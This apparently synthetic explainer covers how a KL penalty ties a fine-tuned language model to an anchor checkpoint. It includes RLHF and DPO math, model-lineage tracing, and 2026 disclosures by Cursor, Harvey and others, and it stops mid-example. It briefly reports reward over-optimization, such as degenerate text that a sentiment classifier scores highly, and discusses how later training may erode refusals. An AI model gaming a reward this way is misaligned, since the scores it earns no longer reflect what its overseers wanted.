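# Fine-tuning from a model with unknown training history: what a KL penalty preserves

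## What is an anchor model, and what does a KL penalty do?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further. A developer starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved set of the model's weights from one point in its training, and continues with new examples or a new reward. This can make the model worse at things it already did well, so many developers add a KL penalty, a term that grows as the new model moves away from a frozen copy of an old one. The frozen copy is the anchor, which most papers call the reference model or reference policy.

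The penalty pulls towards the anchor regardless of what the anchor is like, so it helps to know how an anchor comes about.

### The stages behind a checkpoint

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. All later training is called post-training.

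Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those picks to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as the judges would. They then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues in *Tülu 3* (2024), gives a reward only when a check confirms the answer, as is possible for mathematics problems.

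Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers often include it in other stages by mixing refusals into the SFT data and safety comparisons into the preference data. Lambert and colleagues treated safety as one of several skills, alongside mathematics and coding, and tested it after each stage. Their 405-billion-parameter model averaged 87.7 on six safety tests after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after RLVR. These differences are small and may be noise, but the release contains several possible anchors, which may behave differently.

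Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. In OLMo 2, an open model studied in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), SFT starts from the end of mid-training (a late round of pretraining on selected data), DPO starts from the final SFT model, a first round of RLVR starts from the final DPO model, and a second round starts from the result of the first. Newer pipelines have more stages. The one described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) adds a stage before SFT that extends the model to longer texts, and a distillation step after reinforcement learning that trains the model on the outputs of teacher models.

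Developers start from someone else's checkpoint mainly because pretraining is expensive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. SFT on the same model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining compute. Post-training has grown a good deal since then, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large model.

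### KL divergence

The penalty needs a number for how far one model has moved from another. A language model gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, so the task is to compare two probability distributions. The standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the sum, over all answers $y$, of $p(y)$ times the logarithm of the ratio of $p(y)$ to the other distribution's probability for $y$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The sum is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise.

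Take a prompt about a medicine that has only two possible answers, a plain one and one with a warning attached. The anchor gives the plain answer 90% of the time and the warning 10% of the time. Suppose that fine-tuning produces a model that splits evenly. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{anchor}) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{anchor} \,\|\, \text{new}) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

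The two directions disagree, and for this reason KL divergence is no true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The disagreement grows if fine-tuning removes the warning entirely:

| New model | Plain | Warning | KL(new ‖ anchor) | KL(anchor ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the anchor | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Warns half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Never warns | 100% | 0% | 0.11 | infinite |

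KL(new ‖ anchor) weights each answer by how often the new model gives it, so an answer the new model never gives adds nothing to the sum. Losing the warning adds 0.11 nats to the penalty, about a fifth of what giving it more often adds. This direction, which RLHF normally uses, is called the reverse KL, and KL(anchor ‖ new) is called the forward KL. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, describe the reverse KL as concentrating probability where the anchor is already confident, and the forward KL as pushing the new model to cover everything the anchor does. They add that developers rarely use the forward KL at scale because it is unstable.

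A model described as "close to the anchor" can still differ from it substantially over a whole answer, because the divergence adds up over the answer's tokens. In an early experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) let a model drift 10 nats from its anchor on passages of 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical passage from the new model is about 22,000 times more likely under the new model than under the anchor ($e^{10}$).

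### The training objective

With reinforcement learning, the developer looks for the model that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the new model, with weights $\theta$ that training adjusts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the anchor, whose weights stay fixed. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $x$ is one prompt and $y$ is one answer. The reward $r(x,y)$ comes from a reward model or a checker. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

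In the medicine example, suppose the warning gets a reward of 1 and the plain answer gets 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. Moving from 10% warnings to 50% raises the average reward by 0.4 and the penalty by about 0.05, so training will increase the share of warnings.

The new model writes the answers. The anchor only scores them: it reads the same text and reports how probable it would have found each token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate of the charge at token $t$ as

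$$\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. The reward normally arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty falls on every token.

The divergence is measured only on prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. For InstructGPT, $\mathcal{D}$ held 31,000 prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, and more than 96% of the project's data as a whole was English. The penalty did not directly measure how the model's behavior changed on prompts unlike those in $\mathcal{D}$.

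A value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their rewards to a variance of 1 and used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also multiplies the reward by $(1-\beta)$, so the same $\beta$ there gives a different balance between reward and penalty. Even with $\beta$ and the task fixed, Ziegler's team found that runs differing only in their random seed could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence in nats and let a controller raise or lower $\beta$ by at most 2% per update.

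### The same penalty in SFT and DPO

During SFT the model writes nothing of its own; it learns from answers in a dataset. A developer who wants an anchor there adds a second term to the loss, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y|x) + \beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

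At every position in an example answer, the model being trained and the anchor are given the same preceding text, and each produces a distribution over the next token. The KL penalty measures how much these distributions differ. The full loss therefore pulls the trained model towards both the example and the anchor's predictions on the same text. Some implementations use the forward KL divergence instead of the reverse.

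DPO has no visible penalty, yet the anchor sits inside its loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective above, whose optimum has a closed form, and rearranged it into a loss on pairs:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

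Here $y_w$ is the answer judges preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$ rises under the new model, compared with the same ratio under the anchor. If the rejected answer was 100 times as likely as the preferred one under the anchor, and training reduces this to 10 times, the pair counts as correctly ordered under the loss, even though the new model is still 10 times as likely to give the rejected answer.

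This happens a lot in practice. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at several strengths of the KL constraint, set by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model ordered 71.8% of held-out pairs correctly relative to the anchor, but its own probabilities favoured the better answer in only 49.5%. At $\beta = 0.01$, the second figure rose to 60.5% because the weaker constraint let the model overturn more of the anchor's rankings. But when the constraint was loosened further, to $\beta = 0.005$, the Mistral model's score for following instructions fell, and a second model, Tulu 2, degenerated.

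### Why the penalty exists

The idea predates chatbots. Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it in *Sequence Tutor* (2016) to small networks that wrote melodies and molecular formulas. They wanted to impose rules of music theory without losing what the network had learned from real tunes, so they kept a fixed copy of the trained network and penalized divergence from it.

Ziegler's team applied the KL penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for several reasons. The penalty keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In tasks where people rated only the style of a passage, the reward did not encourage coherence or relevance, so the penalty had to maintain them. When the team removed the penalty and trained for positive sentiment, the model produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which a sentiment classifier scored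 highly.

The second reason, the flawed reward, became the main one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a range of models against one reward model with different values of $\beta$ and had people rate the summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's predictions diverged from the human ratings, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. Ouyang's team also added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a KL penalty against a reference model is still the most popular way to control over-optimization in RLHF as of 2026. Some recent recipes with verifiable rewards drop the penalty.

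None of these purposes is to preserve safety training. In the 2019 work, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, in such a way that training still favoured natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write it fluently, even when the opening was innocent. The accident shows that fluent text near an anchor can have almost any content if the reward favours it strongly enough. It is not evidence that a penalty lets safety training erode, because this anchor had no safety training.

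### Starting from a model and being held to it

A fine-tuned model has a starting point and may also have an anchor. The two are easy to confuse because in most recipes they are the same checkpoint. The starting point sets the initial weights and plays no further part in training. Jaques's team criticized earlier research for using a pretrained network only to initialize reinforcement learning, which then overwrote it. An anchor stays in the training objective until the end. It has no effect at step zero, when the two models are identical, but pulls the new model back toward it once training has changed the new model.

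Researchers have also deliberately used an anchor that differs from the starting model. Liu's team anchored DPO to stronger models than the one in training and found that this helped only when the two models were similar, for instance in architecture or pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues started from their SFT model but tried the original GPT-3 as the anchor, hoping to recover reading-comprehension skills that RLHF had damaged. Neither that change nor a higher $\beta$ fully restored the skills, but mixing pretraining text into the updates reversed the declines on the two test sets they used for tuning.

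The anchor can also change during training. In one experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each round of training uses the previous round's model as its anchor. This in effect weakens the penalty, because drift from earlier rounds is no longer penalized. The same applies to a pipeline of several stages if each stage anchors to the checkpoint it started from. The last stage then penalizes departures from that checkpoint, including the behaviors it acquired in earlier stages, but not departures from any earlier model.

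Cha and Cho observe that most researchers take the anchor as given and study only how closely the fine-tuned model should stay to it. That made sense at OpenAI in 2019 and 2022, because the company had trained the anchor itself, but it makes less sense for a downloaded model. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes, for example, that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, so a developer who starts from it and anchors to it is anchoring to somebody else's post-training. The penalty per nat is the same whether the model moves away from a carefully trained refusal or from an accidental quirk. If nobody has recorded how the anchor got its behaviour, the developer may not know which of these the penalty is preserving.

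## What is usually unknown about an anchor's training?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Most releases come with a licence, some benchmark scores and a description of varying length. A developer who wants to use the model as an anchor also needs its training history: the stages that produced it, the data and rewards used in each stage, and the other models that supplied those data and rewards.

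Suppose a downloaded model refuses to give the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The refusal could have come from several places:

- The model may have inherited it from its parent, the checkpoint whose weights it started from.
- One post-training stage may have introduced it, and a later stage may have strengthened it or half removed it.
- A safety team may have written examples about medicines and overdoses.
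- A reward model, or another model acting as a judge, may have scored cautious answers higher, although nobody meant to train a refusal.
- Another model may have written the example answers and refused in some of them.

The fact most often on record is the parent's name, and it rules out none of these.

### The parent

The website Hugging Face hosts the largest collection of open-weight models, with more than two million. Each model has a page called a model card. The file behind the card can open with structured fields, including `base_model`, which holds the parent model's identifier.

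Uploaders fill in a model's metadata by hand. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a package manager tracks dependencies automatically. Across the 317,133 language models in the study, more than half of the entries for licence and reuse method were empty. The reuse method is how the developer made the new model from the old one, for instance by fine-tuning, merging several models, or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. It matters for an anchor because a quantized copy should behave much like its parent, while a fine-tuned one may not.

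A second trace of the parent is in config.json, a file the Transformers library reads to build the network before it loads the weights. For example, the file for a model called rockchatbot has an entry `_name_or_path` with the value `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`. Software usually writes this entry, so developers don't have to remember to declare it. But the value can be useless, such as the name of a folder on the developer's own machine.

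*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) measured how often the text of a model card identifies the model's parent. It used HuggingBench, a benchmark built from a December 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face. One of the benchmark's tasks is to identify the parent of a derivative, meaning a model made from another model's weights. The cards in HuggingBench keep their prose but not their structured fields. Podstawski wrote a simple program that listed the model identifiers in the prose in order of appearance. The list included the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases, and when it did, the parent almost always came first. The best method originally reported for HuggingBench, which uses links between models and ignores the text, put the right parent first in about 44% of cases when Podstawski reran it.

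The 54.3% is not an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole. The program would have found more parents with the `base_model` field left in. But every test case was a model whose parent was already on record, because scoring required a known answer, so the count excludes models that nobody ever linked to a parent.

Even a correct entry covers only one step of a model's lineage (the chain of models and data behind it). To trace the rest, a developer has to open the parent's card, then the grandparent's, and stop at the first card that leaves the entry blank. Licence terms also tend to get lost along the chain. Tests on the weights can sometimes identify a parent that no card mentions.

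### The stages, and what "base" means

The label "base" is a poor guide for a developer who wants an anchor without anyone else's preference or safety training.

Developers now put question-and-answer data and text written by post-trained models into pretraining. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) found the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked answers, in the data files for the last part of OLMo 2's pretraining. The files also held synthetic problems in a similar style. OLMo 2 had therefore been trained to answer questions before its SFT began. Olmo 3's developers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to transform some of the code for mid-training. The cards for Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which descend from that stage, do not mention this. NVIDIA's pretraining dataset Nemotron-CC-v2.1 includes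 web pages that another Qwen model rephrased or translated.

Refusals can get in the same way. If a model that rewrites web pages declines to rewrite a passage about explosives, and nobody filters its output, the refusal becomes pretraining text. Web crawls also pick up chatbot conversations that people have posted. The data files show only what a base model was trained on, so a developer who wants to know how often it refuses has to give it harmful prompts and read what it writes.

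The other problem is that many companies use "base" for whatever model they started from. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 on someone else's weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, both finished commercial assistants, in a table of "base models".

A harder case is Tenet, a model for legal work. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* says the company post-trained it from "a Kimi K3 base." Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had already post-trained extensively. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot's technical report, Moonshot applied SFT, then used reinforcement learning to make nine expert versions for different domains and levels of effort, and then distilled the experts into one model.

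Harvey probably started from that finished model. The company took its comparison scores for "base models" from a public leaderboard and describes no SFT stage before its own reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say outright which checkpoint it used. An anchor would preserve Moonshot's post-training only if it were the finished K3 rather than the pretrained one.

Distillation from several experts also makes it harder to determine which training stages an anchor went through, and in what order. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a similar final stage in the training of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and each token carries the same KL penalty as in RLHF, with $\beta = 1$ and a teacher in place of the anchor. MiMo's developers add a reward for the final outcome so that the student can do better than any one teacher. The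 teachers can be SFT models, specialists from separate reinforcement learning runs, or a frozen snapshot of the student. The snapshot limits drift on prompts where the other teachers would pull the student too far.

A model trained like this has a history that includes each teacher's training, not just a single sequence of stages. If it refuses a certain kind of request, the cause may be in the training of whichever teacher scored that kind of prompt. A developer who downloads the student model often knows little about its teachers.

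### The models that wrote and judged the data

Adhikesaven's team built ModSleuth to trace such contributions. The system runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and uses only official documents.

ModSleuth starts from one release and collects its technical report, model and dataset cards, code and announcements. It lists every model and dataset they mention and works out which mentions refer to the same thing. This can be difficult because "Olmo 3 32B" in a paper could mean any of several checkpoints. If the evidence doesn't settle which one, ModSleuth keeps the vaguer label. It then rereads the documents and records links between the items, each with a description and the supporting passage. It rejects links without evidence and flags contradictions between sources. A further automatic check resolves some of these cases, and people settle the rest. ModSleuth then repeats the procedure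 on each upstream model and dataset.

A link is direct if the upstream item affected the weights or the training data. Such items include parent checkpoints, models that generated answers, classifiers that filtered web pages, and the data used to train those classifiers. A link is indirect if the item only influenced the developers' decisions, for instance through an evaluation. ModSleuth leaves out passing citations and models used only for comparison.

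The team applied ModSleuth to four releases with unusually full documentation: Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Nemotron 3 Super, from NVIDIA; DR Tulu, which Ai2 helped build for research questions; and SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with access to web search, then checked the evidence for each link and confirmed 1,060 links.

| Release | Verified links | Upstream models and datasets | Longest chain | Links to other organizations |
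|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 305 | 409 (Instruct version) | 8 steps | 75% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 613 | 465 | 5 steps | 76% |
| DR Tulu | 44 | 17 | 2 steps | 82% |
| SmolLM3 | 98 | 78 (Base version) | 3 steps | 76% |

GPT-5.5 Pro, the best general-purpose assistant the team tried, recovered 314 verified links. ModSleuth's advantage came mostly from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which had a lot of upstream material to follow. On DR Tulu, GPT-5.5 Pro did slightly better than ModSleuth, with 46 links.

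The team also made a wider count of 1,654 links, which includes a release's upstream links that ModSleuth found while investigating another release. The shares in the table's last column are based on this count. Of these links, 813 were datasets that a model had trained on, and 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, mostly by other models. Only 28 were links between weights, where one model started from another or developers merged or quantized it. The remaining 463 were indirect.

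Even if every uploader filled in the `base_model` field perfectly, it would cover only the 28. Most of the ways one model shaped another therefore have no standard place in the record. The ratio of 350 to 28 doesn't measure influence, because a single weight link passes on an entire network, while a filter may remove a handful of documents.

The main text of the DR Tulu paper, for example, attributes the training data to OpenAI models. But the appendix mentions that some of the SFT data came from ScholarQA, an Ai2 system that answers questions about scientific literature. ScholarQA's code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so DR Tulu was probably trained partly on Claude's answers, although someone could have changed the default for that run. If a developer now fine-tunes DR Tulu with a KL penalty towards the released checkpoint, the penalty will also preserve any habits that came from Claude.

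The models that judged the training data are just as hard to identify. Olmo 3's developers disclosed that they had used Qwen3-32B as a judge, but only the training scripts show that it scored RL-Zero prompts that had no checkable answer. The reward model for Nemotron 3 Super started from a large Qwen3 model and was trained on preference data that included votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site. Establishing this requires reading NVIDIA's paper, the reward model's card and the card for the preference data. For SmolLM2, a predecessor of SmolLM3, a reward model derived from Llama 3 scored or filtered part of the instruction data. Even if these models wrote none of the data they judged, their scores helped determine which answers the trained model learned from.

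ModSleuth's complete graph, which includes related models outside the four releases, has 9,112 links. Of these, 23.5% had evidence only in training code, 7.3% had evidence only on Hugging Face cards, and a third had evidence from more than one type of source. A developer who reads the card but not the code will miss a good part of the history.

Adhikesaven and colleagues treat their graphs as lower bounds, since outsiders cannot trace a company's use of a private model or filter that it never documented. A model like Qwen3 can therefore appear to depend on very little because its developer has disclosed less. The team also had no complete reference to compare the graphs with. They tried to compile one by hand for a single model, but could not finish it after many hours.

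The count could also be too high in places. Claude models did both the tracing and the checking, so the two steps may share mistakes. Published data can also differ from what a model trained on. For example, Ai2 later replaced some documents in the public copy of an Olmo 3 dataset with the word "[REMOVED]".

ModSleuth sorts the links in its graphs by operation, such as generating or filtering, and not by purpose. A dataset of refusals and a dataset of algebra problems fall into the same category, so you can't tell from the totals how much safety data went into a model. Filtering and judging also leave little or no trace in the weights, so they may be impossible to recover if nobody recorded them.

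### What companies disclosed in 2026

Commercial products built on open-weight models usually come with less documentation than Olmo 3. Several appeared in 2026, and some of their developers were more open than others about the parent model.

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's predecessor to K3. Users noticed references to Kimi, and one asked in Cursor's forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* why neither the launch post nor the documentation had mentioned it. Cursor then confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, added that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the base.

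Cursor's technical report identifies K2.5 as the parent model and describes Cursor's own training in some detail, which consisted of further pretraining on mostly code, a short round of SFT, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Before choosing K2.5, Cursor compared it with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on coding knowledge, on keeping track of a file through many edits, and on how well each predicted Cursor's private code. K2.5 came first on coding knowledge and DeepSeek on the other two. Cursor chose K2.5 because its results were strong overall and it ran efficiently on the company's infrastructure. None of the three tests concerned safety, and the report does not describe K2.5's earlier post-training.

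The report also doesn't identify the anchor. Cursor used a KL term in its reinforcement learning and discusses how best to estimate it, but not which checkpoint it measured the divergence from. That checkpoint could have been K2.5 as Moonshot released it, the model after Cursor's SFT, or a recent version of the model in training. Anchoring to the released K2.5 would have kept Composer 2 close to Moonshot's post-trained model. Anchoring to the SFT checkpoint would have preserved Moonshot's post-training only to the extent that it survived Cursor's own pretraining and SFT, and anchoring to a recent version would have done little more than slow the drift.

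Harvey disclosed more when it introduced Tenet on August 20, according to the date on Kimi's website. It identified Kimi K3 as the parent and published an appendix on its methods. Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, graded the work against rubrics. Moonshot's preferences could therefore have entered Tenet through both the starting weights and the grading.

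Harvey describes several methods for keeping training stable, such as clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the model, but doesn't mention a KL penalty. If there was none, K3 was Tenet's starting point but not its anchor. The benchmarks Harvey reports cover legal and other professional work but not harmful requests, so they can't show whether Tenet refuses those as K3 did.

Neither Cursor nor Harvey explained how Moonshot had trained its models to handle such requests, so their customers have to look in Moonshot's own documents. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* similarly says that European law firms using Tenet would depend on a chain of documentation that begins in Beijing.

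Humain, a Saudi company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, also named its model's parent at launch. Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, reports that humain-m3 is based on MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and that Humain trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. The results Humain announced were for seven Arabic benchmarks.

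The announcement describes humain-m3 as "built on the MiniMax-M3 lineage", which leaves the starting checkpoint unclear. If Humain started from the finished M3, its training on a trillion tokens came after whatever safety training MiniMax had done, and could have undone some of it. If Humain started from an earlier checkpoint, humain-m3 may never have had that safety training.

Naming the parent model seems to be becoming normal. Thomson Reuters, for example, identifies Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B as the starting points for its Thomson models. But a company can use another lab's model without taking its weights, in which case there is no parent to disclose.

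Thinking Machines Lab used synthetic data generated by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, for the first round of SFT on Inkling, its first open-weight model. The lab did not start from a Chinese model's weights, though it largely followed the architecture of DeepSeek V3. Wu (2026) summarizes the lab's technical notes in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a survey for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A Hugging Face report, described by Chen (2026) in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, listed Inkling among large American models that either build on Chinese models or use material from Chinese labs.

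Kimi K2.5 therefore contributed to both Composer 2 and Inkling, but a record of parent models would link it only to Composer 2. The answers it generated for Inkling may have passed on its tone and refusal behavior. Thinking Machines disclosed the source of the data, so a developer who anchors to Inkling can at least find out which model to examine. The `base_model` field alone would not have revealed that source.

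## What does the penalty preserve in theory?

A developer who cannot find out how an anchor was trained can still work out what the penalty should do. The training objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability of every answer in terms of the anchor and the reward. This solution describes a perfectly trained model, and real training sometimes ends up far from it.

### The best possible model

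Take a single prompt, and suppose that training could give any answer any probability. The task is to choose $\pi$ to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while keeping the probabilities summing to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation. It handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

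$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging gives $\ln\pi(y) = \ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta + c$, where $c$ is the same for every answer. Exponentiating both sides, and choosing $c$ so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

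So the best model takes the anchor's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and rescales.

In the medicine example, the anchor adds a warning 10% of the time, a warning earns a reward of 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, for the warning and 1 for the plain answer. At the optimum, 99.96% of answers carry the warning. With $\beta = 1$, the warning's multiplier is only 2.7, and its share rises from 10% to 23%.

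This solution is for the reverse KL. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also gives the optimum for the forward KL, where the multiplier is $\beta/(\tilde Z - r(y))$ and $\tilde Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the same anchor, reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the share of warnings would reach only about 91%, because the forward KL heavily penalizes giving the plain answer very little probability.

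### Odds that do not change

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their odds stay the same as in the anchor. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to every correct solution of a mathematics problem, and the anchor opens its correct solutions with a compliment nine times out of ten. The optimal model will also open its correct solutions with a compliment nine times out of ten. The same goes for tone, language, length and any odd habit, as long as the reward does not depend on it.

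When two answers have different rewards, the optimal model can still favor the one with the lower reward if the anchor favors it strongly enough. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the new log-odds as the anchor's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. In the earlier DPO example, the anchor gives the rejected answer 100 times as often as the preferred one. A reward gap of 0.3 with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the preferred answer's odds by $e^3$, about 20, so the optimal model still gives the rejected answer five times as often. Yang and colleagues stress that this is the correct trade-off between the reward and the penalty, not a failure of RLHF.

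If the anchor gives an answer zero probability, the fine-tuned model must too, because any other value would make the reverse KL infinite. This hardly ever applies to language models. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives every token at least some probability. An answer that the anchor gives once in a billion times can therefore become more common. If only that answer gets a reward, and the reward is 1, its probability rises to about one in 45,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and to about a third at $\beta = 0.05$. But training can only reward answers that the model actually writes, and the model would need around a billion attempts to write this one, so in practice the result is much the same as if the answer had started at zero.

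### The anchor as a prior

Bayesian statistics also updates beliefs by multiplying a distribution by a factor for each possibility and rescaling. The prior is the distribution before the evidence, the factors measure how well each possibility fits the evidence, and the posterior is the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the anchor as the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence from the reward, and the optimal model as the posterior.

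They support this reading by rewriting the objective as

$$\beta\ln Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the new model, so maximizing the objective is the same as bringing the new model as close as possible to $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, notes that the mathematics is the same as in variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior.

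This is why the penalty protects fluency and variety. Without it, the best model would give only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly. The penalty makes the target a whole distribution, most of whose structure comes from the anchor. The size of $\beta$ determines how much the evidence counts. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to taking the reward almost as absolute truth.

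Korbak and colleagues also distinguish fine-tuning toward a bad target from fine-tuning that fails to reach its target. An anchor with unwanted behaviors makes the target bad, and a better training algorithm would only reproduce those behaviors more closely.

They admit that their account is preliminary. It does not explain why average reward in RLHF experiments tends to grow in proportion to the square root of the divergence, and it offers little help in choosing $\beta$. It also takes a pretrained model as the prior, whereas a downloaded chat model has usually been through several updates, so a developer who anchors to it is using somebody else's posterior as a prior.

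### How rewards add up across stages

Suppose an earlier developer started from an original model $\pi_0$ and trained it to the optimum for a reward $r_1$ with coefficient $\beta_1$. The result is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_1(y)/\beta_1}$. A second developer downloads that model, uses it as the anchor, and trains with a different reward $r_2$ and coefficient $\beta_2$. Applying the formula a second time gives

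$$\pi_2(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r_1(y)/\beta_1 \,+\, r_2(y)/\beta_2}$$

The second developer has in effect trained on both rewards, without necessarily knowing that $r_1$ existed.

Take a harmful request that the original model refuses 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. The earlier stage rewards refusal, with $r_1/\beta_1 = 5$. That multiplies the odds by $e^5$, about 148, and lifts refusals to 94%. What happens next depends on the second reward:

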